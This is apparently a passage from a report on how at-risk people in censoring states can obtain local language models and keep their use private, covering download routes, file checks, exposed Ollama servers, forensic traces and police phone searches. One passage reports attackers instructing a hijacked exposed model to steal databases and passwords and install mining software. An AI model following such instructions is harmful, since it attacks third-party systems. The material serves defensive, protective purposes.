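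This is the clearest evidence that people in a hostile state could get open-weight models even with the international internet cut, but it is limited. ILNA does not name the domestic sites, report how many people used them, or explain how to check that a file is genuine.

For an at-risk user, an Iranian download site has the same weakness as an Iranian chatbot, because the state can demand its records or make it offer an altered file. But the site's operator learns only that someone downloaded a model, while a chatbot's operator receives every question. Iranians have reason to worry about domestic services in general. Iran International, an opposition broadcaster based abroad, quotes a user who alleged that the Iranian app Rubika checks the photos on people's phones. The allegation is unproven, but it shows why some people would rather not install anything from a domestic source.

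The second shutdown lasted 88 days, until 26 May, according to O'Neil (2026) of the American Foreign Policy Council. When access returned, the monitoring group NetBlocks measured connectivity at about 86% of its earlier level, but the analysis firm Kentik put actual traffic at about 40%. NetBlocks also found new restrictions on app stores (Zambian Observer, *Iran's internet returns under tighter restrictions, NetBlocks says*), so Iranians who can browse the web may still be unable to install a runner from an app store. In Freedom House's 2026 ranking of internet freedom, Iran's score fell from 13 to 9 out of 100, level with China and Myanmar, according to Radio Farda.

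### Guides for Russian phones

Russian websites openly publish instructions for local models. AndroidInsider.ru presents Gemma 4 as an answer to internet outages, which it says are no longer rare in Russia in 2026. Its author used the model for several days on a vivo X300, a high-end phone that became noticeably hot during long requests. The guide tells readers to install Google AI Edge Gallery from Google Play or GitHub, download the model over Wi-Fi and then test it in flight mode.

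The author evidently got both the app and the model, but others may not be able to. A country can block the site that hosts the model while leaving the app store open. In March 2026, Human Rights Watch's *Russia* (2026) reported that the authorities were increasingly blocking messaging apps and circumvention tools. Two months later, after reports of trouble with GitHub, the Russian regulator said it was not restricting the site (*Russia not blocking GitHub*, Interfax, 2026). This is the regulator's own account, and it could change its policy at any time.

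Russia's first law on AI does not forbid foreign models. The law covers general-purpose models with at least a billion parameters (Thotahewage and Tarasenko, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Draft Law Passed by the State Duma*). From March 2027, the government may name situations in which people must use Russian models. The explanatory note mainly mentions state information systems, but the final list could be longer. *Russia adopted its first AI law* (Association of European Businesses) adds that the authorities have not yet introduced specific penalties.

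So a Russian who downloads Gemma for private use does not break this law. An officer who finds it on his phone at a checkpoint may still give him trouble, but the same is true of many ordinary apps.

### Chinese users and domestic model sites

China blocked Hugging Face on 7 May 2023, according to data from GFWeb, a project that measures Chinese censorship. *New data reveals exactly when Chinese …* (2024) reports that Hugging Face did not mention "regrettable accessibility issues" in the country until October 2023.

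Chinese users can get models despite the block. Alibaba runs its own model-sharing site, ModelScope, and Chinese companies produce many of the leading open-weight models. A person in China can probably get a capable model more easily than someone in a poorer country where Hugging Face is not blocked.

Chinese download sites are less useful to a dissident than to a programmer. If a site knows who downloaded a file, the Chinese authorities can demand that information, although so many people in China download models that a record of one download reveals little. The political training described earlier is a larger problem. The models on a domestic site are likely to include those most reluctant to discuss Tiananmen or Xinjiang, and a user who wants a different model may have to get past the firewall. Someone who travels abroad can download a foreign model there and bring it home, but a border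 officer may search the laptop.

### Uganda

Uganda punishes sex between men with life imprisonment and, under a 2023 law, with death in some cases. It is not on Voidly's list of countries that block Hugging Face, or among the six countries that American chatbot companies refuse to serve. A gay man in Kampala can therefore probably download a model without a VPN. His main difficulties are likely to be the cost of a suitable phone and of the data to download the model.

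The Ugandan government also shut down the internet on the eve of the 15 January 2026 election (Human Rights Foundation, *HRF’s AI for Individual Rights Newsletter #6*, 2026). Before the shutdown, the opposition candidate Bobi Wine had urged people to install Bitchat, an app that passes encrypted messages between nearby phones over Bluetooth, and hundreds of thousands did.

This shows that a trusted public figure can persuade many Ugandans to install unfamiliar software within days. Doing the same with a language model would be harder. Bitchat is a small download and needs no powerful chip, while even a small model takes up about a gigabyte. People also had an obvious reason to install Bitchat, which was to reach each other on election day. A man who wants advice about his parents may not be able to tell anyone why he is installing a model.

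### What a download reveals

When someone downloads a model over an encrypted connection, the internet provider normally sees the name of the site, the time and the amount of data, but not the name of the file. However, the sizes of public model files are publicly known, so a 2.5 GB transfer from Hugging Face narrows down which model it could be. The site itself receives the file name and the user's internet address. For some models, Hugging Face also requires the user to log in and accept a licence, which ties the download to an account.

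| Route | Who can find out | What they can learn |
|---|---|---|
| App store | Apple or Google | The account and the app |
| | Internet provider | Contact with the store, time, amount of data |
| Hugging Face or GitHub | The site | Internet address, file, any account |
| | Internet provider | Name of the site, time, amount of data |
| The same sites through a VPN | VPN company | The user's address, the site, amount of data |
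| | Internet provider | Use of a VPN, time, amount of data |
| Domestic download site | The site, and a state that can demand its records | Internet address, file, any account |
| Memory card | The person who supplies it | That the user has the model |
| Satellite broadcast | Nobody through the network | Nothing |

A VPN hides the site from the internet provider, but the provider may still notice several gigabytes of VPN traffic. Iran's main telecommunications company inspects data packets to recognise VPN connections, according to *Stealth Signals Are Bypassing Iran’s Internet Blackout* (2026), an article reposted by Telkom University. Its writer belongs to the group that runs a satellite service for Iranians.

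In most countries, the download reveals much less than the conversations would. Students, programmers and people with poor connections all download Gemma, so a record of the download does not suggest that someone is gay or a dissident. The download also happens only once, whereas an online chatbot receives a message every time its user has a question. Choosing a model or app whose name advertises sexual content or the absence of safety rules can undo this advantage, because it reveals more about the person downloading it than one that Google recommends to everybody.

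Where someone downloads the files also matters, because whoever manages the router on a shared home connection may be able to see which sites each phone contacts. A man who fears his brothers more than the police could use the Wi-Fi at a university or a café, if a download of several gigabytes would not stand out there.

### Altered apps and model files

A user who cannot reach the official source has to get a copy from somewhere else, and someone may have altered it. The user should check the runner most carefully, because an altered runner can do more harm than an altered model.

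Comparing checksums works only if the published one reaches the user by a different route from the file, because someone who can alter a model on a memory card can also write a matching checksum on the same card. A friend abroad could read the real one out over the phone, or the user could write it down before a shutdown. The user should compare all 64 characters of a checksum made with the common SHA-256 method. The first eight have only about 4.3 billion possible combinations, so an attacker could keep making small changes to a bad file until those eight matched.

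A digital signature avoids some of this trouble. The developer signs the file with a secret key, and anyone who has the matching public key can check the signature. An attacker who changes the file cannot produce a valid signature for it without the secret key. The user has to obtain the correct public key only once to check both this version and later ones.

Android uses such signatures, but they protect updates better than first installations. Once a genuine app is on the phone, Android will not accept an update signed with a different key. If the user has never had the app, Android accepts any valid signature, including one from a stranger who altered PocketPal and signed the result. Installing the runner from an official store while it is available is therefore much safer, even if the user doesn't have a model yet.

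It is unknown whether anyone has spread altered runners or models to catch dissidents. But attackers have often disguised spyware as useful apps, and a shutdown helps them because people become less choosy about where they get software.

### Memory cards and one-file models

The simplest way to get a model to someone without a connection is to carry it. A helper with good internet downloads the runner and the model, checks both and copies them to a memory card or USB stick. On an Android phone or a computer, the recipient can then install the runner and import the model without going online. An iPhone normally accepts apps only from the App Store, so its owner needs to have installed the runner already.

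Memory cards formatted with the older FAT32 file system cannot hold a file larger than 4 GB. E2B fits, but AndroidInsider.ru's 5 GB version of E4B does not. Helpers should test the card on a similar phone before visiting the recipient, because they may not get a second visit.

Computer users have an easier option in the llamafile described earlier, a Mozilla project listed by PrivacyTools that works on Windows, Mac or Linux without installation. They can run it from the stick and take the stick away afterwards, although the computer may still keep a record that the program ran.

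A memory card avoids the internet provider but requires a helper to deliver it. If the police arrest the helper, they may learn who received a card. Each recipient is in less danger if the helper gives many people the same card, with first-aid guides and translation tools as well as a model, than if the helper delivers a special card to a gay man.

### Satellite broadcasts

NetFreedom Pioneers, an American non-profit group, has a way to send files to Iran without the internet. Its service, Toosheh, broadcasts them on an ordinary satellite television channel:

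1. The group's staff choose news, videos, guides and software, and pack them into a bundle of 1 to 5 GB.
2. Their program disguises the bundle as part of a television signal, and a satellite over the Middle East transmits it.
3. The viewer tunes a household receiver to the channel and records the signal on a USB stick.
4. The viewer plugs the stick into a computer or phone, where Toosheh's software unpacks the files.

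A dish and receiver cost less than $50 in Iran, and most households have access to satellite television although the government officially prohibits it. The receiver sends nothing back, so the group claims that nobody can detect who has received a bundle. This is true of monitoring the network, but a police officer could still find the USB stick that holds the bundle.

The government can jam the signal by beaming noise at the receivers in an area, but this takes a lot of power and works only over short distances. Toosheh sends extra data that the software can use to reconstruct missing pieces. This normally takes up 5% of its bandwidth, and up to 25 or 30% during jamming. With an ideal method, a quarter of the bandwidth can make up for losing a quarter of the pieces, so sending a 2.5 GB model would require transmitting about 3.3 GB (2.5 ÷ 0.75).

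A language model suits this service well in some respects, because everyone can use the same file, the file rarely changes, and the broadcast costs no more for a million receivers than for one. A 1 GB model would fit easily into a bundle. E2B would take up half of the largest bundle, leaving less room for news and medical guides that people may need more urgently.

Toosheh has sent software to Iranians, including tools against censorship and surveillance. Neither the group's account of its 2026 broadcasts nor TechRadar's *They can’t block the sky* mentions a language model. The same method could deliver one, but there is no evidence that anyone has used it to do so.

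Funding is another limit. The US State Department stopped funding Toosheh in August 2025, and the group suspended the service in Iran. Private donors later provided the roughly $50,000 a month needed to restart it, but only for a few months.

Other offline networks are too slow to transfer a model. DW describes radio mesh networks, in which small transmitters pass messages to each other without the internet. Each message holds about 237 bytes, so sending a 1 GB model would take more than four million messages.

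### Teaching people to use a local model

People who get the files also need to know which one to open. The Human Rights Foundation, an American non-profit, made a video in which its technical lead, Justin Moon, teaches the exiled Burmese activist Win Ko Ko Aung to run Ollama. The same newsletter recommends TranslateGemma, Google's set of open-weight translation models for 55 languages. In June 2026, Moon also took part in Oslo Freedom Forum's *Freedom AI 101* (2026), a half-hour workshop for human rights defenders.

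These efforts show that a trusted organisation is willing to teach the subject, but they fall far short of supplying software and models to people inside a hostile state. Aung lives in exile, and people who can attend a conference in Oslo can travel more freely than most at-risk users. The foundation does not report how many people went on to use a local model.

Toosheh's experience suggests a better way to reach people who cannot travel. A teacher in western Iran told the group that he regularly took its files to students in remote villages. Someone like him could install a model, show one person how to use it and come back when it stopped working. But the police would want to question the visitor, just as they would the helper with the memory card.

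### When the route is a crime

None of the legal sources for Iran and Russia describes possessing a language model as an offence. The danger comes mostly from how the user gets it. According to Index on Censorship, people in wartime Iran could be prosecuted for trying to get past the government's block. An Iranian could therefore commit an offence by using a VPN to download Gemma, even though a state-tolerated news agency was recommending the same kind of software.

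Satellite internet is riskier still, too risky to use just to get a chatbot. Starlink, an American service that connects users directly through satellites, could deliver a model in minutes, but O'Neil reports that new Iranian legislation makes it a crime even to possess the equipment. Slashdot's *Smuggled Starlink Terminals are Beating Iran's Internet Blackout* quotes the BBC as reporting prison terms of up to ten years for importing or distributing more than ten devices. The authorities may also be able to locate a terminal by its radio signals.

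In China, police have fined people for using unauthorised VPNs. DW warns that some countries also punish the use of unauthorised radio equipment, which is another reason not to rely on mesh networks. Accepting a memory card from a friend breaks none of these rules, but the files on it might break others. A court that treats banned news or anti-censorship tools as evidence against someone will still do so if the card also holds a language model.

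### Estimating how many people could get a local model

Nobody has measured how many people in hostile states could get and use a local model. The table gives a rough estimate for Gemma 4 E2B on a phone, multiplying the share of adults who clear the first obstacle by the share of those who clear the second, and so on. Most of the percentages are assumptions, chosen only to show how the obstacles combine.

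| Step | Iran, connection restored | Iran, global internet cut | Uganda | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owns a smartphone | 80% | 80% | 35% | Assumed |
| Phone has at least 6 GB of memory | 45% | 45% | 20% | Requirement from AndroidInsider.ru; shares assumed |
| Can get the runner and model without using a domestic site | 60% | 0.1% | 60% | Middle figure from Psiphon's users; others assumed |
| Can set them up alone | 25% | 100% | 20% | Assumed |
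| **Result** | **5.4%** | **0.04%** | **0.8%** | |

For Iran with the connection restored, the calculation is 0.80 × 0.45 × 0.60 × 0.25 = 0.054. The shutdown figure is Psiphon's 100,000 remaining users divided by the country's 90 million people. It leaves out people with approved SIM cards, Starlink or another circumvention service. Nearly everyone who could still use Psiphon was technically skilled, so the last step in that column is 100%. Multiplying by 25% would count the same obstacle twice.

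The results depend heavily on the assumptions. In the first column, 70%, 30%, 40% and 10% give 0.8%, while 90%, 60%, 86% and 50% give 23%. The 86% is NetBlocks's figure for restored connectivity. During the shutdown, domestic sites could have raised the result from 0.04% to 2.7% if 30% of people with a suitable phone could use such a site and a quarter of those could set up the model. But they would have had to trust a site that the state could control.

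Help from another person changes the result most. If a helper brings the files and sets up the phone, the last two steps no longer matter, and the share rises to 36% in Iran and 7% in Uganda. A smaller model would help most in Uganda, where a helper could set one up for 21% of adults if 60% of smartphones had at least 4 GB.

An adviser with a particular client doesn't need these percentages, because the adviser can check the phone's memory in its settings, check whether the app store opens, and ask whether the client knows anyone who could safely bring a memory card.

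## Checking what leaves the device and what stays stored on it

After installing a runner and a model, a user still has to check whether their questions stay on the device and what record the device keeps of them. Harmless questions about cooking or football are enough for both checks, and using them avoids exposing a real secret if the app fails.

### Testing the app offline

The rough test mentioned earlier, asking a question offline, is more reliable if the user follows these steps:

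1. Turn on flight mode and make sure Wi-Fi is off too, because some phones leave it on.
2. Close the app completely, open it again and select the model by name.
3. Start a new chat and ask a question the app has not answered before.
4. Do the same with every feature the user plans to rely on, such as photos, documents and dictation. A model may run on the phone while the keyboard sends the user's voice to a server.

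If the model answers while the phone is offline, it can run on the device. But once the phone is back online, a mixed system could send the same question to a server, and a dishonest app could send questions it has saved.

Phones show how much data each app has used, which helps to rule out the possibility that the app that runs the model is sending conversations off the device. If the app has used no data after a week of chats with the connection on, it has almost certainly sent nothing. Any amount above zero is hard to interpret because text takes up so little space. A thousand English words are about 6 KB, so a megabyte of traffic could be a few update checks or more than 150,000 words of private conversation.

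On a computer, an adviser can use Wireshark, a program that lists network traffic, to see which servers the runner contacts. Encryption normally hides the content of that traffic, but if the runner contacts a server each time the user presses send, that needs an explanation.

Keeping the runner offline permanently is safer still. On a computer, a firewall can block its network access, and some versions of Android let users turn off network access for individual apps. The user then has to transfer updates by hand.

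### Features that send text elsewhere

Some runners, including Ollama since 2025, list models that run on a company's servers beside those on the device. A user can recognise a server model because it is ready without a long download, is far too large for the device's memory, or fails the flight-mode test. The most likely accident is that someone finds a local model's answers disappointing and switches to a better model in the same menu, without realising that it sends their prompts to the company's servers. These models usually require an account, so never signing in to the runner gives some protection.

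A local model can also pass text to other programs. LM Studio lets a model use connected tools and by default asks the user before each use, according to *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (2026). One click on "Always allow all tools" stops it from asking. If a tool searches the web, the model writes the search terms from the conversation. When a man in Kampala asks where he can take an HIV test, the search company may receive his question and the name of his city. He can avoid this by leaving such tools disconnected.

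Many programs also send their developers reports on which features people use and on crashes, and a crash report can contain part of a conversation. The runner's settings and privacy policy should mention these reports, but policies need careful reading. Arm's *Privacy Policy*, which covers the chip designer's phone runner, states that the app does not "collect, store, or transmit" personal data. The next sentence mentions a chat history on the user's device, so "store" can only refer to Arm's own systems, but a worried reader could easily conclude that the phone keeps nothing.

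### Automatic backups

A backup can put the conversation on a company's server even if the runner sends nothing. iPhones can back up most apps' data to iCloud, Apple's online storage, and by default Apple holds the keys to these backups. Android phones can back up app data to a Google account if the app's developer allows it. These Android backups are limited to 25 MB per app, which is too small for a model but enough for about four million words of chats. A short flight-mode test won't reveal iPhone or Android backups, because phones often back up at night while they charge.

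An iPhone owner can exclude a single app from backups in the settings. On Android, the user may have to turn off app data backup altogether.

On a computer, LM Studio keeps its conversations inside the user's personal folder, which backup programs usually copy, so the chats could end up on a drive in the living room or in an online account that a woman shares with her husband. Turning off the backup does not remove existing copies, so the user has to delete those separately.

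### Model servers that other people can reach

Ollama consists of a server that runs the model and a program that sends it questions. The server normally listens only at 127.0.0.1, the address a computer uses to connect to itself. One setting opens it to other devices. Someone with a weak phone might change that setting so the phone can use the model on their laptop.

*Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that Ollama's local interface requires no login. Anyone who can reach an open server can therefore use its models, copy them or add new ones. A home router normally blocks strangers on the internet, but it doesn't keep out someone on the same Wi-Fi, such as a brother.

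Some people open their servers to the whole internet. In the newest count, the security company Rapid7 found 7,675 open Ollama servers on 10 November 2026. According to Cornelißen, the lists of models on 4,209 of them (55%) contained signs that strangers had accessed the servers. The true share may be higher, because a stranger who only uses a model already on the server adds nothing to the list.

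Other counts are much larger. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* recorded 175,108 servers over 293 days, but 36% of them appeared only once. Cyera's *Bleeding Llama* (2026) puts the number at about 300,000. Censys' *Ollama Drama* counted 10,600, including only servers identified with high confidence.

| Count | Open Ollama servers | What the number covers |
|---|---|---|
| Cyera, May 2026 | About 300,000 | An estimate of servers reachable from the internet |
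| SentinelLABS | 175,108 | Every server seen at least once in 293 days |
| Censys | 10,600 | High-confidence identifications; 1,500 answered a test question |
| Rapid7, November 2026 | 7,675 | A scan on one day |

These methods differ too much for the table to show whether the problem is growing or shrinking. But private users are clearly among those affected. Depending on how SentinelLABS sorted the networks, between 32% and 56% of the servers in its data were on the networks of telephone and internet companies, which include home connections.

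Attackers also look for such servers. A Symantec decoy that looked like an unprotected AI service received more than 127,000 requests, according to Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026). Most came from people or programs searching for AI servers or trying stolen passwords for them. One group tried to use the decoy's model to plan and run attacks on other systems, instructing it to steal databases and passwords and install cryptocurrency-mining programs.

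An open server can also expose what its users typed. In May 2026, Cyera described a flaw in Ollama that let outsiders read parts of the server's memory, including users' questions. The attacker uploaded a model file labeled as larger than it was. Ollama read past the end of the file into whatever was next in memory and saved the result as a new model, which the attacker then made Ollama send to another machine. None of this required a password. A later version of Ollama fixes the flaw. Updates matter even for a server that accepts no outside connections, because a malicious web page could take over such a server if it was badly configured, according to SC Media's *Nvidia NemoClaw vulnerability allows full control of AI agent’s local model server*.

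Ollama does not accept connections from other devices by default, according to SentinelLABS and the Ollama documentation that Cornelißen cites. Cyera claims that it does, possibly confusing it with Ollama's version for Docker, a system for running packaged software, which does accept them.

A user can check the setting by opening the computer's local address, followed by :11434, in a browser on a second device on the same Wi-Fi. If the page shows "Ollama is running", other people on the network can reach the server too.

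### A forensic test of three runners

A runner that passes all these checks can still save everything the user types. A forensic researcher tested this with Ollama, LM Studio and llama.cpp, each on both Windows 11 and Ubuntu Linux.

The researcher used virtual machines, which are simulated computers, and copied each one's disk before and after installing a runner to see which files had appeared. The researcher then gave each runner ten scripted prompts, some ordinary, such as "How to make cake?", and some containing an unusual keyword that would be easy to find later. The researcher copied the contents of working memory during the chats, then shut the machine down normally and looked for the prompts on its disk.

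| Runner and how the researcher used it | What the disk contained |
|---|---|
| LM Studio, in its chat window | All ten prompts and all replies, with times, model and settings |
| Ollama, at the command line | All ten prompts, but no replies in the history file |
| llama.cpp, with the prompt in the command that starts it | The prompts, in the command history |
| llama.cpp, in interactive mode | No prompts |

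LM Studio's records were the most revealing. It saves each chat as a readable file whose name contains the time the chat began, to the millisecond. Anyone who opens the folder can read a man's questions about his sexuality and the model's answers without special skill.

Ollama's history file contains only what the user typed at the command line, but a question such as "How do I tell my parents I'm gay?" is revealing even without the reply. Prompts sent from other programs don't appear in this file. Many people use Ollama through a separate chat program, which often keeps its own database, so conversations may be stored on the computer even when the history file is empty.

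The result for llama.cpp in interactive mode is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that no prompt text was stored on the device. The researcher looked for prompts where each runner normally records them, and interactive mode has no such record. The text was still in working memory while the program ran, and the operating system could have written part of it to disk.

These findings come from a single researcher's preprint on software versions from around August 2025. A newer version may save more or less, so an adviser should repeat the test on the version the client will use, by typing an unusual word into a chat and then searching the computer for it. The small number of prompts, ten, matters little because a program designed to save every message will do so each time. A more important limitation is that the researcher tested no phones or Macs and did not encrypt the disks, so the results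 don't show what someone could recover from a locked phone.

Forensic companies already sell tools for this kind of search. Binalyze's *ai models* describes a product that collects Ollama's and Hugging Face's records of the models on a computer. Binalyze notes that a model's presence does not prove that anyone ran it, but a folder of dated conversations does prove it.

### Why convenient programs keep more

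LM Studio keeps so much because it needs the saved text to list past chats and continue them. Ollama saves typed prompts so that the user can bring them back with the arrow key. llama.cpp's interactive mode has fewer convenience features, so it has less to save.

Asking a model about a document creates the most copies. When a user gives LM Studio a PDF, it keeps the file, extracts the text and splits it into searchable pieces. The extracted text can remain after the user deletes the original, and the uploaded file can remain after the user deletes the chat. If the volunteer in Sudan typed up her handwritten list this way, the beneficiaries' names could be in several places on her laptop even if she deleted the finished table.

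Logs contain less text but reveal habits. Ollama's logs normally record when the server started and when it loaded a model, which is enough to show when someone was using it. In debug mode, which is meant for finding faults, they can also include prompts and replies. LM Studio sorts its server logs by month and keeps a separate archive of requests to the model, including those from other programs, so deleting a chat from the list may leave a copy in the archive.

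The operating system also copies data from memory to the disk. When memory fills up, the system moves some of the data to a swap file. A large model makes this more likely because it uses much of the available memory. Hibernation writes the contents of memory to the disk before the computer switches off.

Databases can keep text that the user has deleted. Many chat programs use SQLite, which keeps its database in an ordinary file. When the user deletes a message, SQLite usually marks its space as free but leaves the old text there until new data overwrites it. Recent changes may also be in a separate file called a write-ahead log. A forensic program can search both files for messages that no longer appear in the chat window.

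### What ChatGPT leaves on a computer

An online chatbot also leaves traces on the user's computer. For *Digital Forensic Investigation of the ChatGPT Windows Application*, Wanniarachchi Kankanamge, McKenna and colleagues (2025) used the app on a Windows 11 computer for tasks that might interest a criminal investigator, such as writing an email from an invented bank. They copied the computer's working memory before and after deleting the app and found text from the email both times. Restarting the computer would normally clear this memory, but they had not done so between the two copies.

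Traces of ChatGPT remained in the Windows registry, a database of settings, after the app was deleted and the computer was switched off. These traces can show that the app was once installed, but they reveal far less than a saved conversation would.

The researchers also report recovering prompt history from the disk, but the disk results they describe are mostly file locations, logs and a timeline. The conversations they examined in detail came from an export of the user's ChatGPT account. Anyone who can open the account may be able to request the same export and read years of chats at once. Neither this study nor the test of local runners covered encrypted disks.

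The two experiments used different prompts and methods, so they can't establish exactly how much more one program leaves than the other. But they show that the complete text is easiest to find in files on the computer with LM Studio and in the account with ChatGPT. Signing out of ChatGPT therefore hides more from a relative who searches the laptop than closing LM Studio does.

### Precautions that reduce the record

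Users should first encrypt the whole device, because this protects chats, caches, logs and swap files, including those they don't know about. Current iPhones and most Android phones encrypt their storage once the owner sets a passcode. On a computer, the user should check that encryption is on. Encryption protects a device best when it is off, and doesn't help against someone who makes the owner unlock the device.

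The next step is to avoid creating a history. If the runner has a temporary chat mode or a setting that turns history off, the user should turn it on before asking the first private question. Ollama, for example, has a setting that stops it from saving prompts typed at the command line. The user can then repeat the test with the unusual word to see whether the setting worked.

Switching to llama.cpp because it keeps fewer records suits only some people. It is harder to use, and an investigator may take the choice as a sign that the owner knows how to avoid leaving evidence. Someone who can explain LM Studio as a popular program for schoolwork may find it harder to explain a program without windows or buttons.

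Users should not upload passports, identity cards, medical files or lists of names, even to a model that runs entirely on their own device. Most questions can be answered without the original document. Someone who wants help with an official letter can type out the difficult paragraph and leave out the name and case number.

A user who deletes chats every Sunday exposes at most a week of them if someone gets into the device, provided that the deletion works and no backup has a copy. On a phone, removing the runner normally deletes both its stored history and the model, which may be hard to download again. On a computer, uninstalling the runner often leaves its data folder behind, so the user has to delete the conversations first. People who know they are under investigation should speak to a lawyer before deleting anything, because destroying evidence can be a crime.

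### What deletion cannot guarantee

Deleting a file usually removes its entry from the disk's index but leaves the contents in place until something overwrites them. Modern solid-state drives often clear the freed space automatically, but the user can't see when this has happened. If the whole device is encrypted, whatever remains is unreadable without the key. On an unencrypted computer, an expert might be able to recover recently deleted chats.

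A program that remembers facts about its user makes deletion harder. *MemCut* (2026) tested assistants with long-term memory on 456 facts. Deleting the message that disclosed a fact reduced the share of questions about it that the assistants answered correctly, from 91–95% to 57–60% in one system. But 85 to 99% of the facts could still be recovered from the remaining memory, because most of the evidence was in other conversations. A further clean-up that searched for related material still left 48 to 86% recoverable.

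A man might delete the message in which he wrote that he is gay but keep chats about his arranged marriage, an HIV test and a male friend he misses. Someone who read those chats could still infer that he is gay.

In *AfterDeleteBench* (2026), a single direct question still recovered a fact in about two thirds of cases after the original record was deleted when the memory was organised in layers, but never when it was flat. Both papers tested experimental memory systems rather than LM Studio or Ollama, so their percentages don't apply to ordinary chats. The results are still a good reason to turn off any feature that remembers the user, and to delete whole conversations rather than single messages.

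Deletion also doesn't remove copies that the runner doesn't control, such as old backups, screenshots, text the user pasted into a message and anything screen-recording software has captured.

### Defaults for a runner built for at-risk users

Most of these precautions depend on the user finding a setting and remembering to use it. A frightened person with ten minutes alone will probably not look through menus, so a runner for at-risk users should be safe by default.

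The runner should keep each chat only in working memory and discard it when the user closes the app. If the user chooses to save a chat, the runner should encrypt it with a passphrase different from the phone's passcode, since a relative may know the passcode. Deleting a chat should also delete its uploads, extracted text and log entries. The developer should turn on SQLite's option to overwrite deleted data with zeros.

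The runner should also accept a model file from the phone's storage and then work without network access. It should offer no cloud-hosted models, send no usage reports and exclude its data from the phone's backups. It should refuse connections from other devices unless the user turns them on and sets a password.

| Default | What existing runners do |
|---|---|
| Save no history | llama.cpp saves no prompts in interactive mode; LM Studio saves everything; Ollama saves prompts typed at the command line; Arm's app keeps a history on the phone |
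| Encrypt any history that the user saves | LM Studio and Ollama save readable text; Arm's policy does not mention encryption |
| Delete uploads together with the chat | LM Studio can leave them behind |
| Work offline with a model file from storage | Arm's app does |
| Accept no outside connections without a password | Ollama accepts none by default, but asks for no password once the user opens it |
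| Ask before a tool sends anything out | LM Studio does by default |

LM Studio, Ollama's command line and Arm's app do not meet the first default. llama.cpp in interactive mode comes closest, mainly because it does so little, but its developers did not design it for a man hiding a phone from his brothers. Another runner may do better, and an adviser can test any runner against the list in about an hour.

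A runner for at-risk users needs to save no chats by default, but it also needs an encrypted place to save a few. A user who has finally found the right words for a letter to his parents will want to keep them, and if the runner can't store them safely, he may paste them into a notes app that copies everything to an online account.

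## Preparing for a search or seizure of the device

A saved conversation is most at risk when the police have both the phone and its owner, because they then don't need an order that binds a foreign company and often don't need special equipment. In the prosecutions of queer people that defence lawyers have described in Egypt, Lebanon and Tunisia, the police took evidence from phones rather than requesting it from technology companies.

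### How police search phones

The largest study of this kind is by ARTICLE 19 (2024), an organisation that defends freedom of expression. With local partners, it surveyed 5,018 people, interviewed 93 and held discussion groups with 94. The participants were LGBTQ people in Algeria, Egypt, Iran, Jordan, Lebanon, Morocco, Sudan and Tunisia.

Of the 93 interviewees, 47 had had a device searched. ARTICLE 19 thinks the share was about as high among the survey respondents but has no accurate figure for them. The local researchers chose interviewees who had experienced arrest, abuse or violence, so the risk for LGBTQ people in general is probably much lower. But the police searched, or tried to get into, the devices of nearly all the interviewees who had dealings with them. This finding is more useful to an at-risk user, because it gives anyone who could be arrested good reason to plan for a search.

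| What interviewees reported | Number out of 93 |
|---|---|
| A search of a device | 47 |
| Police learned of their sexuality or gender identity from the device | 18 |
| Police used photos or videos against them | 17 |
| Police used messages against them | 13 |
| Police used dating apps against them | 10 |
| Police called or messaged people in their contacts | 7 |
| Police made them unlock the device with a face or fingerprint | 7 |
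| Police got into the device with outside technology | 4 |

Some of these counts may be too low, because they include only people who brought the matter up.

Of 29 court files on prosecutions of queer people in Egypt, Lebanon and Tunisia, 26 involved a search of a device. Lawyers in these countries say that officers mostly scroll through the phone by hand. They open WhatsApp, Facebook and the photo gallery, then use the search box in each app to look for names or sexual words. Some officers also check the web history.

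A runner's stored history would be just as easy to search this way. Many runners show a list of past chats as soon as they open, often with titles taken from the first question. If the man whose parents want him to marry has saved his conversation, an officer could find it in less than a minute.

Police have used much weaker evidence than that. A Sudanese interviewee had deleted everything he thought was risky, but officers found a message in which his partner called him "Habibi", a common term of affection. They called the two men gay and threatened them with a forced medical examination.

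Egyptian prosecutors often use messages to support a charge of inciting or advertising "debauchery". Unlike a message, a question typed into a local model has no human recipient, so it should be poor evidence of advertising. But officers could still use it to frighten a man into confessing. In one Algerian case, police got into a man's phone and found the dating app Grindr, and under pressure he admitted his relationship with the interviewee.

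People at risk cannot rely on a court to throw out evidence from an illegal phone search. Egyptian lawyers say that when the police have searched a phone illegally, the public prosecutor searches it again, and courts treat the second search as correcting the first. The passcode goes into the case file, so the prosecutor and the judge can open the phone later. Tunisian law lets judges reject evidence that police obtained illegally, but they rarely do.

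ARTICLE 19's research contains little evidence about how police treat chatbots, because 73 of the 93 interviews took place before OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. Officers who use chatbots themselves may now look for them.

### Apps that count against their owner

Some apps are dangerous to have on a device even if they contain nothing. ARTICLE 19 found that the police treated having Grindr or another gay dating app as enough reason to arrest someone. Tinder, which people of all orientations use, did not raise the same suspicion until somebody read the messages.

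Small details can expose a phone's owner just as an app can. Grindr's notification sound gave away a Moroccan police officer to his colleagues. An Egyptian had followed every safety rule, but an explicit WhatsApp message appeared while an officer was searching the phone. Another Egyptian went to collect a lost phone from the police, forgetting that its wallpaper showed two men kissing.

Having a runner (an app that runs language models on the device) is less revealing than having Grindr because, like Tinder, runners are used by many kinds of people, including students and programmers. The police did not treat a runner as evidence in any of the cases here. The greater risk is that an officer opens the app and finds something the user saved. Some runners let the user store standing instructions for the model, and an instruction such as "You are a counsellor for gay men" would be revealing even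 if the user had deleted every chat.

Hiding apps is already the most common protection among the people ARTICLE 19 surveyed. When asked how they protect themselves, 2,239 of the 5,018 respondents (45%) mentioned disguising an app's icon, and 1,645 (33%) mentioned deleting all their apps. An Egyptian interviewee had changed the name and icon of a dating app and told the police he had forgotten his social media passwords. The police found nothing and released him after holding him overnight.

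A user could also disguise the runner's icon if the phone or the app allows it, but this only helps against a quick search by hand. Software that copies the phone's contents works with files, so the icon makes no difference. Deleting the runner is more thorough, but it also deletes the model. Someone who often passes checkpoints could keep the model on a computer at home and carry a phone without it.

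### Phones with too little on them

In several of ARTICLE 19's cases, the authorities released people because they found nothing. One Egyptian was carrying an old phone without apps when the police arrested him with friends. They released him, but his friends, whose smartphones held incriminating data, got six months in prison. Another Egyptian was reported for a post in memory of the activist Sarah Hegazy, but had replaced their account on the advice of a local group. This person refused to open the phone except in front of the prosecutor, who found only the new account and ordered their release.

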